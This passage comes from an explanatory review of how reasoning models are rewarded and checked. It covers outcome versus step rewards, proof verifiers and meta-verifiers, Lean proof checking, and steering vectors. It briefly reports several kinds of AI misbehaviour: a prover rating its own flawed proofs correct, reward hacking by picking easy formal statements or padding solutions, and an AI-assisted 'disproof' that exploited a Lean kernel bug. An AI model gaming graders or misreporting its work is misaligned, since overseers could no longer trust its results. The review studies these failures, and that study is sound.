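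The fall in miracle steps may also be somewhat exaggerated. When Mang and colleagues counted the types of flaw, they left out flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, because a rubric reward could not correct those. Training pushes the rubric-trained model towards full marks, so the count could miss more of its flaws than of the other model's.

The annotators could rule out a biased judge, but not the influence of Gemini as a strong teacher. The rubrics and scores included some information from Gemini about what each solution needed, which the answer-trained model did not receive. Having Gemini score solutions without rubrics would at least separate the effect of the rubric format from that of the teacher. Mang and colleagues considered this too expensive because it would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem instead of one, and they acknowledge that they cannot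 fully separate the two effects.

They also argue that the model did not raise its reward simply by writing more, because longer solutions were less likely to pass Gemini's check (a correlation of −0.24). This is weak evidence because hard problems tend to produce both longer solutions and more errors, so the correlation could be negative even if padding raised the reward.

### Better answers with worse reasoning

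Palandye and colleagues avoided the teacher problem by computing rewards with fixed rules. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K using GRPO and five rewards. The process reward was the fraction of steps whose numbers matched a calculation in the human-written reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The mixed rewards were weighted averages of the process and outcome rewards.

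| Reward | Right answers, 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |

In Palandye and colleagues' experiments, process-only training produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid solutions. Only about 10 of its 45 solutions were valid, compared with 18 for outcome-only training, and their lengths differed from the reference by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that process-only training produced more valid steps and solution lengths closer to the reference.

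The design of the reward probably explains this result. A step earns credit if its number matches the reference solution, even if the surrounding text is wrong or the step does not follow from the previous one. A model can therefore earn rewards for a rambling solution that contains the right calculations. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found frequent contradictions in the process-only solutions. The reward also penalizes a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference.

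The gain in accuracy may come mostly from extra information rather than from rewarding steps as such. The process reward used every calculation in the human-written solutions, while the outcome reward used only the final number in each. The untrained model's 33.1% is also not a fair baseline, because that model had to answer without any working.

Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once. A ten-point gap on 1,319 problems is too large to result from the choice of test questions, but a second training run might have given a different gap. It might also have changed the odd result in the fourth row, where adding a little process reward to the outcome reward lowered accuracy. The team suggests that the two signals conflicted.

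Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) report a result in favour of answer rewards in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*. In two early training runs, a model rewarded only for right answers reached 34% accuracy, while one that earned partial credit from a language model judge reached 31%. They dropped the judge and mention the comparison only in passing. They do not give the number of test problems, but their other tests used 100. With 100 problems, each score would be uncertain by nearly five points either way, so the three-point difference is very weak evidence that answer rewards work better.

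Their setup may also have put partial credit at an unusual disadvantage. They sampled only two solutions per problem, and with a group of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring solution the same advantage whether the gap is 0.9 or 0.01. A small inconsistency in the judge's scores could therefore affect training as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

The paper's main experiment kept the answer reward but changed the starting point. Amjith and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the first step of a solution, sometimes with a deliberate error, and rewarded it for reaching the right answer. When the first step contained an error, the model usually had to find and correct it to earn the reward. After this training, the model solved 24 of 100 test problems that began with an error, compared with 19 after ordinary training. The five-problem difference is again small for a test of this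 size. Both versions solved 41 of 100 normal problems.

### Could answers be enough in theory?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes does not take far more data than learning from step labels, even though an outcome label contains less information than a set of step labels.

In this setting, each step has a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner observes only the total for each of many solutions. It looks for step scores that add up to these totals, then uses them for training.

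A small example shows how totals can be enough. Suppose that every solution has one of two openings, both of which lead to the same equation, and then one of two endings. The learner has seen three of the four combinations:

| | Ending 1 | Ending 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Opening 2 | 0.5 | ? |

Changing from ending 1 to ending 2 lowers the total by 0.3, so the missing total must be 0.2. The learner can therefore rank all four solutions without being given a score for any individual step. The totals don't determine the individual scores, because adding 0.1 to both openings and subtracting 0.1 from both endings would fit just as well. But such errors cancel out when the scores are added.

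The theorem extends this idea to long solutions and imperfect data. With high probability, the error in the estimated average reward of a new policy is at most a constant times

H^1.5 × √(C × L ÷ n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions in the data, and L grows slowly with the number of scoring rules under consideration. C measures coverage and is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some situation and how often the data contain the same combination. If the new policy takes a step in 50% of its solutions and the data contain it in 5%, C is at least 10.

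Under this bound, doubling the number of steps could require eight times as much data for the same accuracy, though this growth is still far slower than exponential. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms, not from a fundamental lack of information in outcomes.

The coverage assumption is hard to meet in written reasoning. In the example, both openings led to the same situation. For a language model, the situation is normally all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation, even if they reach the same equation. Suppose a new policy always takes a step that appears in the data half the time, at each of ten points in a solution. C is then 2^10, or 1,024, and with twenty such points it is over a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that write token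 by token. Poor coverage also weakens the guarantees for step labels, so the comparison between the two kinds of data still holds, but both guarantees may be of little use for long solutions.

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of solutions, while reinforcement learning collects new ones as the policy changes. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) showed in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome feedback can still be enough if coverage is good. But they also constructed a two-step problem where it needs far more data than step feedback. When the number of features that determine the reward doubles, the data needed roughly quadruples with step feedback but is roughly squared with outcome feedback, so a thousand samples would become a million.

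Both papers analyze how many samples are needed and largely set aside how much computation is needed. Even when the data contain enough information, finding step scores that fit the totals, and then the best policy for those scores, could take a lot of computation.

False positives are a more basic problem. Jia and colleagues define the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards, so a bad step always lowers the total by the right amount. But a check of the final answer gives Solutions A and C the same score, and more data of this kind would only reinforce the learner's equal rating of the two.

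Jia and colleagues also proved that rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome, while rewarding each step for the chance of success itself can lead to a worse one. This supports the choice Setlur and colleagues made for their progress rewards, though false positives distort those rewards too.

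## How are steps rewarded when the task is a proof?

To reward a model for proving something, a grader has to look at the steps, because the problem already states the conclusion. If a problem asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, every attempt, good or bad, can end with "so the sum is even". A program that compared only final lines would give all of these attempts full marks.

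An outcome reward for a proof depends on whether the whole argument is valid, which requires every step to be valid and the steps together to establish the claim. On a short-answer problem, Solution C gets full marks for a right answer despite its bad steps. Correctly grading the whole proof rules out such false positives, but the reward is only as reliable as the grader. The grader can be a language model that reads ordinary mathematical prose or a program that checks proofs written in code.

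### Training a grader, and a check on the grader

DeepSeek, which had dropped PRMs while developing R1, trained a language model to grade proofs in 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A model called the verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and give it a score, with this reward:

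verifier's reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The verifier works without a reference solution, so it can grade proofs of statements nobody has proved before. But this reward ignores the list of faults. If an expert gave a proof 0 because of a gap in step 4, a verifier that gave it 0 for an imaginary mistake in step 2 would still earn full reward, even though, like Solution C, it was right for the wrong reason.

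Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults the verifier reports are real and whether they justify its score. The meta-verifier learned from experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. Its rating multiplies the verifier's reward, so inventing a fault now lowers the reward even when the score is right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that get high ratings from the meta-verifier without being better.

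The model that writes the proofs, called the prover, starts from the verifier's weights and trains with GRPO. Shao and colleagues noticed that when a model wrote a proof and graded it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. To discourage this, they made the prover grade its own work and rewarded it for doing so accurately:

prover's reward = 0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × (1 − |prover's own score − verifier's score|) × rating of the self-assessment

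If the self-assessment gets the top rating of 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A failed proof receives a reward only if the prover reports the failure. A good proof always receives more, so the prover maximizes its reward by fixing the faults it finds before it finishes. But the accuracy of the prover's self-assessment is measured by its agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a gap and scores the proof 1, a prover that reports the gap and scores its own proof 0.5 receives at most 0.88.

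As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new training examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues produced these labels by spending more computation on each proof:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or out of the dataset.

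If one analysis had a 20% chance of catching a subtle flaw, at least one of sixteen independent analyses would catch it 97% of the time. But if each analysis also had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a flaw in a sound proof, 56% of sound proofs would get at least one false alarm, so the meta-verifier has to check the reported flaws. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no agreement rate.

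Repeated analyses don't help when the verifier misses the same flaw every time. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. DeepSeekMath-V2 seems exposed to this risk because its prover starts from the verifier's weights and the next verifier starts from a model that combines both roles.

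The verifier also gives the whole proof a single score. Its written analysis can identify the faulty step, but training still spreads the penalty over the whole proof, as it does with an outcome reward.

### Results with and without revision

Shao and colleagues first tested single attempts, without revision, on 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics. The DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier graded the attempts, which gave DeepSeekMath-V2 an advantage because it had trained on that verifier's scores.

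They then let the model revise its proofs of 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model reread its proof and self-assessment and tried again, up to eight attempts in all. The average score rose substantially with more attempts. The proofs the model rated highest also scored much better than average, so its self-assessments tracked proof quality, at least as the verifier judged it.

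The contest results are more convincing because human experts graded them. For each contest problem, the model began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. In every round it chose the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, and wrote 512 revised proofs, one for each pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Points |
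|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report expert-graded scores on these contests only for the full search, so it is unclear how many points the model could have earned in one attempt.

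### Checking every inference by machine

In the proof assistant Lean, a proof is usually a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic replaces the current goal with simpler ones, and the proof is finished when no goals are left. Lean expands the tactics into a complete formal proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. Lean rejects a proof with a gap, even a plausible one that a tired reader might miss. If the kernel works correctly, an accepted proof has no invalid steps.

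In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the "disproof" exploited a programming mistake in the kernel. A slightly outdated version of an independent checker also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the problem.

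Lean now comes with several extra checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. In November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

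### Lean's feedback as a reward for each step

When a proof fails, Lean reports which tactics caused errors. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns these reports into step rewards, so it needs no trained PRM. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first faulty one score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1.

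Training combines these scores with an ordinary GRPO reward for the whole proof. The whole-proof advantage applies to every token, while the tactic's advantage, which is its score minus the group's success rate, applies only to its first token. That token usually names the tactic and so determines what kind of move the model makes. If two of eight attempts succeed, the advantages are:

| Tactic | From whole proof | From tactic | Total at first token |
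|---|---|---|---|
| In an accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

Valid tactics in a failed proof still get a penalty, only slightly smaller than the one for invalid tactics. The difference matters more when every attempt fails, because the whole-proof advantage is then zero for all of them, while the tactic scores still penalize invalid tactics twice as much as valid ones.

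Kim and Yun trained a 7-billion-parameter model, STP-Lean, on 10,000 examples. The figures below are the share of problems for which Lean accepted at least one of 64 attempts. MiniF2F consists mostly of competition problems, and ProofNet of undergraduate mathematics.

| Reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
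| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Using both rewards raised the MiniF2F score by only 1.3 points over the whole-proof reward and made no difference on ProofNet. With 32 attempts, the combined reward was ahead by 1.4 points on MiniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. When Kim and Yun gave valid and invalid tactics in failed proofs the same penalty, the model still reached 58.7% on MiniF2F. Much of the gain on MiniF2F may therefore come from extra weight on the choice of tactic, and less from information about which step went wrong.

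Tactic rewards are also limited because Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. Kim and Yun found that training on tactic scores alone stopped improving too early because it lacked an overall goal, which the whole-proof reward supplied.

### What an accepted proof can still get wrong

A Lean proof establishes the statement in the code, which may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

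That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. If a model in training could write its own formal statements, choosing easy ones would be an obvious form of reward hacking.

Lean code can also openly omit a paper's main theorem. According to Xena, this is true of about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with accompanying code. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything.

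Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Suppose someone translates Solution C into Lean. After the line "6 + 1 = 7", they could use a standard linear arithmetic tactic to conclude that x = 7. The tactic would ignore that line and solve the original equation correctly, so Lean would prove that x = 7 without confirming the false rule.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written argument. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often translations go wrong. If the formal statement is correct, the theorem still holds despite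 a mismatch. But rewarding written steps based on a loose translation could reinforce bad steps during training.

### How far checked proofs now reach

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers using the determinant's formula without the minus signs. The determinant of an n × n grid can be computed by a method whose number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The new proofs establish that no such method exists for the permanent.

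Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The first bound equals n raised to the power c × (log n)^(1/3). Because this exponent grows with n, the bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

Both proofs have Lean versions, about 73,000 lines for Anthropic's and 440,000 for OpenAI's, according to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026). Aaronson considers this certification well beyond what a journal would normally require. He expects some people to dismiss the proofs over slight differences between the Lean and prose versions, and has little patience for that. These results show what Lean can certify, but not whether step rewards helped train the models.

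Lean can also guide the search for a proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) tested agents that wrote proofs and checked them in Lean. The best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

### How accurate are the graders?

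For natural-language proofs, the best graders still make many mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts grade the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, with larger penalties for larger disagreements.

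Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No model in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier works under this harder condition, which also applies to any open problem.

Here are results for four models that had the reference solution and marking scheme, grading each proof once or taking the most common of 16 grades:

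| Grader | Agreement, once | Agreement, 16 votes | Average error in marks, once | Average error in marks, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | +1.35 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | +1.73 | +1.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | +2.24 | +2.15 |

Three of the four general models graded too generously, and voting barely changed that. Extra grading reduces random mistakes but not a consistent tendency to overlook gaps. A policy rewarded by Kimi K2.5 would gain about two undeserved marks out of seven on proofs like these. The sample covers only six problems, though. DeepSeek also trained its verifier specifically on expert scores, so that verifier may well do better than these general models.

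Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade and then judge the arguments. This raised Gemini's agreement to 0.63 and cut its average error to +0.34 marks, but the method needs a reference solution.

Different graders' errors sometimes cancel out. In *MathNet* (2026), four models graded Claude Opus 4.5's solutions to 35 olympiad problems and gave it scores ranging from 31.4% to 72.2%. Their average was 46.0%, close to the human experts' 46.8%. An accurate average is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict on each proof, which reinforcement learning needs.

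Lean makes far fewer errors of this kind, but it covers less mathematics. A language model can try to grade any written proof, whereas Lean needs a formal definition of every object involved. A recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, took over 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's standard library, according to Xena. Someone who understands both the mathematics and the code still has to check those definitions.

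Once a formal proof exists, checking it usually takes little computation, though very large proofs can need much more. According to de Moura, con-leche checks the whole standard library, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory, and the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In training, even small delays matter because the checker has to run on every attempt. Kim and Yun counted any proof that took longer than 15 seconds as a failure. When they cut the limit to 5 seconds, results got worse because Lean ran out of time on too many proofs, including fairly simple ones.

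## What does adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states do to its reasoning?

Steering, the simplest form of latent control, repeatedly adds the same vector to a model's hidden states as it writes. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare it with the two usual ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the intermediate computation. When the vector is removed, the model behaves as it did before.

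Steering is based on the assumption that a model represents a behaviour, such as checking its work, as a direction in the space of its hidden states, so that adding a vector in that direction produces more of the behaviour. Ostermann and colleagues argue that this assumption only needs to be roughly true for steering to work.

### From two sets of text to one vector

The basic recipe has four steps:

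1. Collect some text that shows the behaviour and some that doesn't.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its hidden states at one layer.
3. Subtract the average state for the second set from the average for the first. The result is the steering vector, v.
4. While the model writes, replace the hidden state h at that layer with h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

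Suppose hidden states contained only two numbers. A model's states just before it checks its work are (3, 2) and (5, 4) in two texts, which average (4, 3). Its states just before it carries on without checking are (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (3, 1).

The model has now finished a line of algebra, and its state is (2, 2). Suppose the later layers start the next line with "Wait" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2.5 − first number)):

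| α | New state | Chance of "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | 12% |
| 0 | (2, 2) | 38% |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 2.5) | 73% |
| 10 | (32, 12) | almost 100% |

With α = 10 at every token, the model would write "Wait" repeatedly. If the second number tracks how much geometry a problem involves, and the checking texts happened to contain more geometry, then adding v also pushes the hidden state for an algebra problem towards geometry.

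### Choosing the layer, position and strength

Researchers usually steer at the model's middle layers, because hidden states in the earliest layers can mostly reflect individual words. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, estimated how much a vector at each layer would change the model's next-token probabilities. They chose the layer with the largest effect, excluding early layers where the vectors closely matched particular words. For backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another, they chose layer 12 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

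A model's behaviour may be determined before any sign of it appears in the text, so Venhoff and colleagues averaged hidden states over the start of each backtracking passage and the token just before it.

The value of α means little without the length of v, because researchers scale v differently. Venhoff and colleagues gave their vectors the same length as the average hidden state, while others use a length of 1. This is why one experiment below uses α = −100 and another never goes beyond 0.2.

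### Small gains on simple problems

Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, looked for a direction that would improve reasoning in general. Their positive examples were problems that the model solved. Failed reasoning was harder to define, so they tried two kinds of negative example: problems that the model got wrong, and strings of 75 random characters. They mainly used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the differences between positive and negative examples vary most, instead of averaging those differences.

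Two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, were tested on completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to", where the correct next word is Mary. Mistral-7B-Instruct was tested on GSM8K and on short deductions, such as working out what Gertrude fears if she is a mouse and mice are afraid of wolves.

Accuracy rose on all three tasks compared with the same model at α = 0, which was the only baseline. The paper plots the gains without giving numbers and describes the Pythia models' gains as slight. A vector from the deduction task also raised GSM8K accuracy about as much as one from GSM8K itself. Højer and colleagues think this suggests that the vector captures something common to reasoning tasks. But if the negative examples were random characters, the vector might mostly capture the difference between ordinary text and gibberish, which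 is also common to both tasks.

On GSM8K, accuracy rose when Højer and colleagues subtracted the vector. Principal component analysis doesn't determine which direction along the line represents success, so researchers have to try both, and they tried strengths from −3 to 3. The graph of accuracy against strength was jagged, so the best setting may be partly due to luck. If a model's true accuracy were 50%, and 20 useless settings were each tested independently on 100 problems, the best would typically score about 59%. The effect is smaller when all settings are tested on the same problems, but choosing the strength on a separate set would have removed the doubt.

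Adding the vector can correct individual reasoning steps or introduce errors into them. In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the model must find the total. Without steering, the model added 2 and ½ to get 2.5. With α = −2.6, it first worked out that half of 2 is 1 and then correctly answered 3. In another problem, the model correctly took 30% off 180 to get 126 without steering, but got 120 with α = 3.

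### More checking is not better checking

Other vectors target a specific behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues studied three distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1. They used GPT-4o to label where the models' answers to 500 tasks backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or recalled a fact. For each behaviour, the vector was the average hidden state in the passages with that label minus the average over all the text.

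On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing increased each behaviour in the models, and subtracting them reduced it. Venhoff and colleagues show the changes only in a graph, but describe the reductions as significant. They didn't measure whether steering produced more correct answers. They also note that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled passages.

Whether extra checking helps depends on how good the checks are. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right before any checking. The table shows its final accuracy if it checks 30% or 90% of its solutions:

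| Quality of the checks | Checks 30% | Checks 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fix 60% of wrong answers, spoil 5% of right ones | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Fix 20% of wrong answers, spoil 10% of right ones | 78.8% | 76.4% |

A backtracking vector could move a model from the first column to the second, but it might not improve the checks. If the vector made the model write "Wait" after the faulty first line of Solution B, the model would still have to detect that it had not multiplied the 2 by 3, because a fixed vector contains no information about that mistake.

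### A direction that sets how long a model thinks

Some of this control operates before the model starts writing its solution. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded hidden states at the marker that opens a model's thinking. A linear formula using only these states predicted how many tokens the model would use for thinking, with a correlation of 0.84 between the predicted and actual numbers.

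They then looked for a direction in the hidden states that could account for the prediction. They subtracted the average hidden state for level 1 MATH problems from the average for each of the four higher difficulty levels. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction and were longer for harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra thinking the model did on those problems.

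Sheng and colleagues steered the models with the average of these vectors. Subtracting it raised the score of the token that ends the thinking, so the models stopped sooner and generally became less accurate. Adding it made them think for longer and sometimes slightly improved accuracy:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.77% → 83.00% | 28.33% → 29.58% | 44.41% → 44.67% |
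| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.17% → 92.65% | 50.42% → 55.00% | 58.13% → 58.80% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.67% → 94.05% | 61.25% → 67.08% | 62.19% → 63.02% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.05% → 94.67% | 63.75% → 67.50% | 63.46% → 64.11% |
| QwQ-32B | 95.90% → 96.03% | 65.42% → 66.67% | 31.25% → 31.25% |

The largest gain, on AIME, amounts to fewer than two of the contest's 30 problems. Adding the vector more strongly did not improve accuracy further and could reduce it. The vector may be more useful for saving computation, because subtracting it on easy questions greatly shortened the model's reasoning without making the answers worse.

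### Vectors for types of logic

Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made separate vectors for deductive reasoning (drawing conclusions from premises), inductive reasoning (generalizing from cases) and abductive reasoning (finding the likeliest explanation). They gave the model a strong prompt and a weak prompt for each problem, and kept the pair if the model succeeded with the strong prompt and failed with the weak one. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the hidden states produced under the two prompts, and used its weights as the vector.

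The vectors came from logic and language tasks, but Wang and Lei also tried them on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B. A refined version encouraged the three vectors to share information while keeping each close to features specific to its own type of reasoning.

| Vector | Unsteered | Original vector | Refined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | 76.26% | 78.31% | 79.37% |
| Inductive | 76.26% | 77.75% | 78.33% |
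| Abductive | 76.26% | 78.24% | 78.62% |

Wang and Lei conclude that the vectors contain useful information about reasoning that transfers to new tasks. But the three original vectors gave nearly the same gain even though they were almost at right angles to one another, as random vectors in so many dimensions would be. Each vector might help for a different reason, or adding any of many vectors of modest size might help this model a little. Comparing them with random vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

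The results on the original tasks also depended on how the model chose its tokens. When it always took the most probable token, the abductive vector raised accuracy on the abductive task from 32.27% to 39.19%. When Wang and Lei averaged over five sampled answers instead, accuracy rose only from 39.01% to 39.10%. They left out unfinished answers, so a vector could change the accuracy by changing which answers the model finished.

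### How a fixed vector goes wrong

Adding too large a vector to a model's hidden states damages the text it generates. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, explain that this can move the hidden states outside the range that normally accompanies the target behaviour. In their example, a method steers Gemma-2-2B unusually strongly, and the answer breaks down into repeated fragments such as "here" and "for the".

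The best steering strength depends on the behaviour being steered, even within one model. Vogels and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B on several behaviours unrelated to mathematics and measured how many off-target responses each vector corrected. Raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 reduced the share of responses corrected from 93% to 69% in a test of refusals, but increased it from 2% to 22% in a test of preferences for immediate rewards. Their own method adjusts the strength at every token.

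A vector can also pick up whatever else distinguishes the two sets of text. *RealControlBench*, a 2026 benchmark for steering, uses correct solutions by GPT-5.1 as positive examples and the steered model's own solutions as negative ones, so any difference in style between the two models can end up in the vector. The benchmark also accepts a positive example if its final answer is right, so a false positive like Solution C would count as good reasoning.

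The third problem is that marker words are an unreliable guide to behaviour. Researchers often search for words such as "wait" or "verify" to find places where a model checks its work. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 541 such places in solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They cut off each solution just before the marked paragraph and had the model continue ten times. The behaviour never reappeared at 54% of the places, and it reappeared in at least eight of the ten continuations at only 36 places (6.7%).

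Zhuang and colleagues infer that most keyword matches are coincidental. That inference may be too strong, because a model can make a real check at a point where it usually carries on. But if the hidden states at such points contain only a weak signal of checking, including them makes the average less useful.

### Removing the noise from the vector

Zhuang and colleagues' remedy builds on SEAL, a 2025 method that uses all the keyword matches. SEAL subtracts the average hidden state in ordinary working paragraphs from the average in paragraphs that reflect on the work or switch approach. It then uses this difference to steer the model away from reflection, because these models often repeat checks without making progress.

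The first change is to keep only the 36 stable points. Ten continuations give a rough estimate of how often the behaviour returns, but a point with a true rate of 50% would pass the test only about 5% of the time.

The second change removes topic information from the steering vector. Zhuang and colleagues run the model on the questions alone and find the four directions in which its hidden states vary most between questions. They remove the part of the steering vector that lies along those directions. In the two-number example, removing the geometry direction would change v from (3, 1) to (3, 0).

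They built the vector from 100 training problems and applied it at layer 20 of 28 with α = −100. These are the accuracies on MATH-500 when the model could write at most 4,096 tokens:

| Model | Unsteered | SEAL | Filtered, topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

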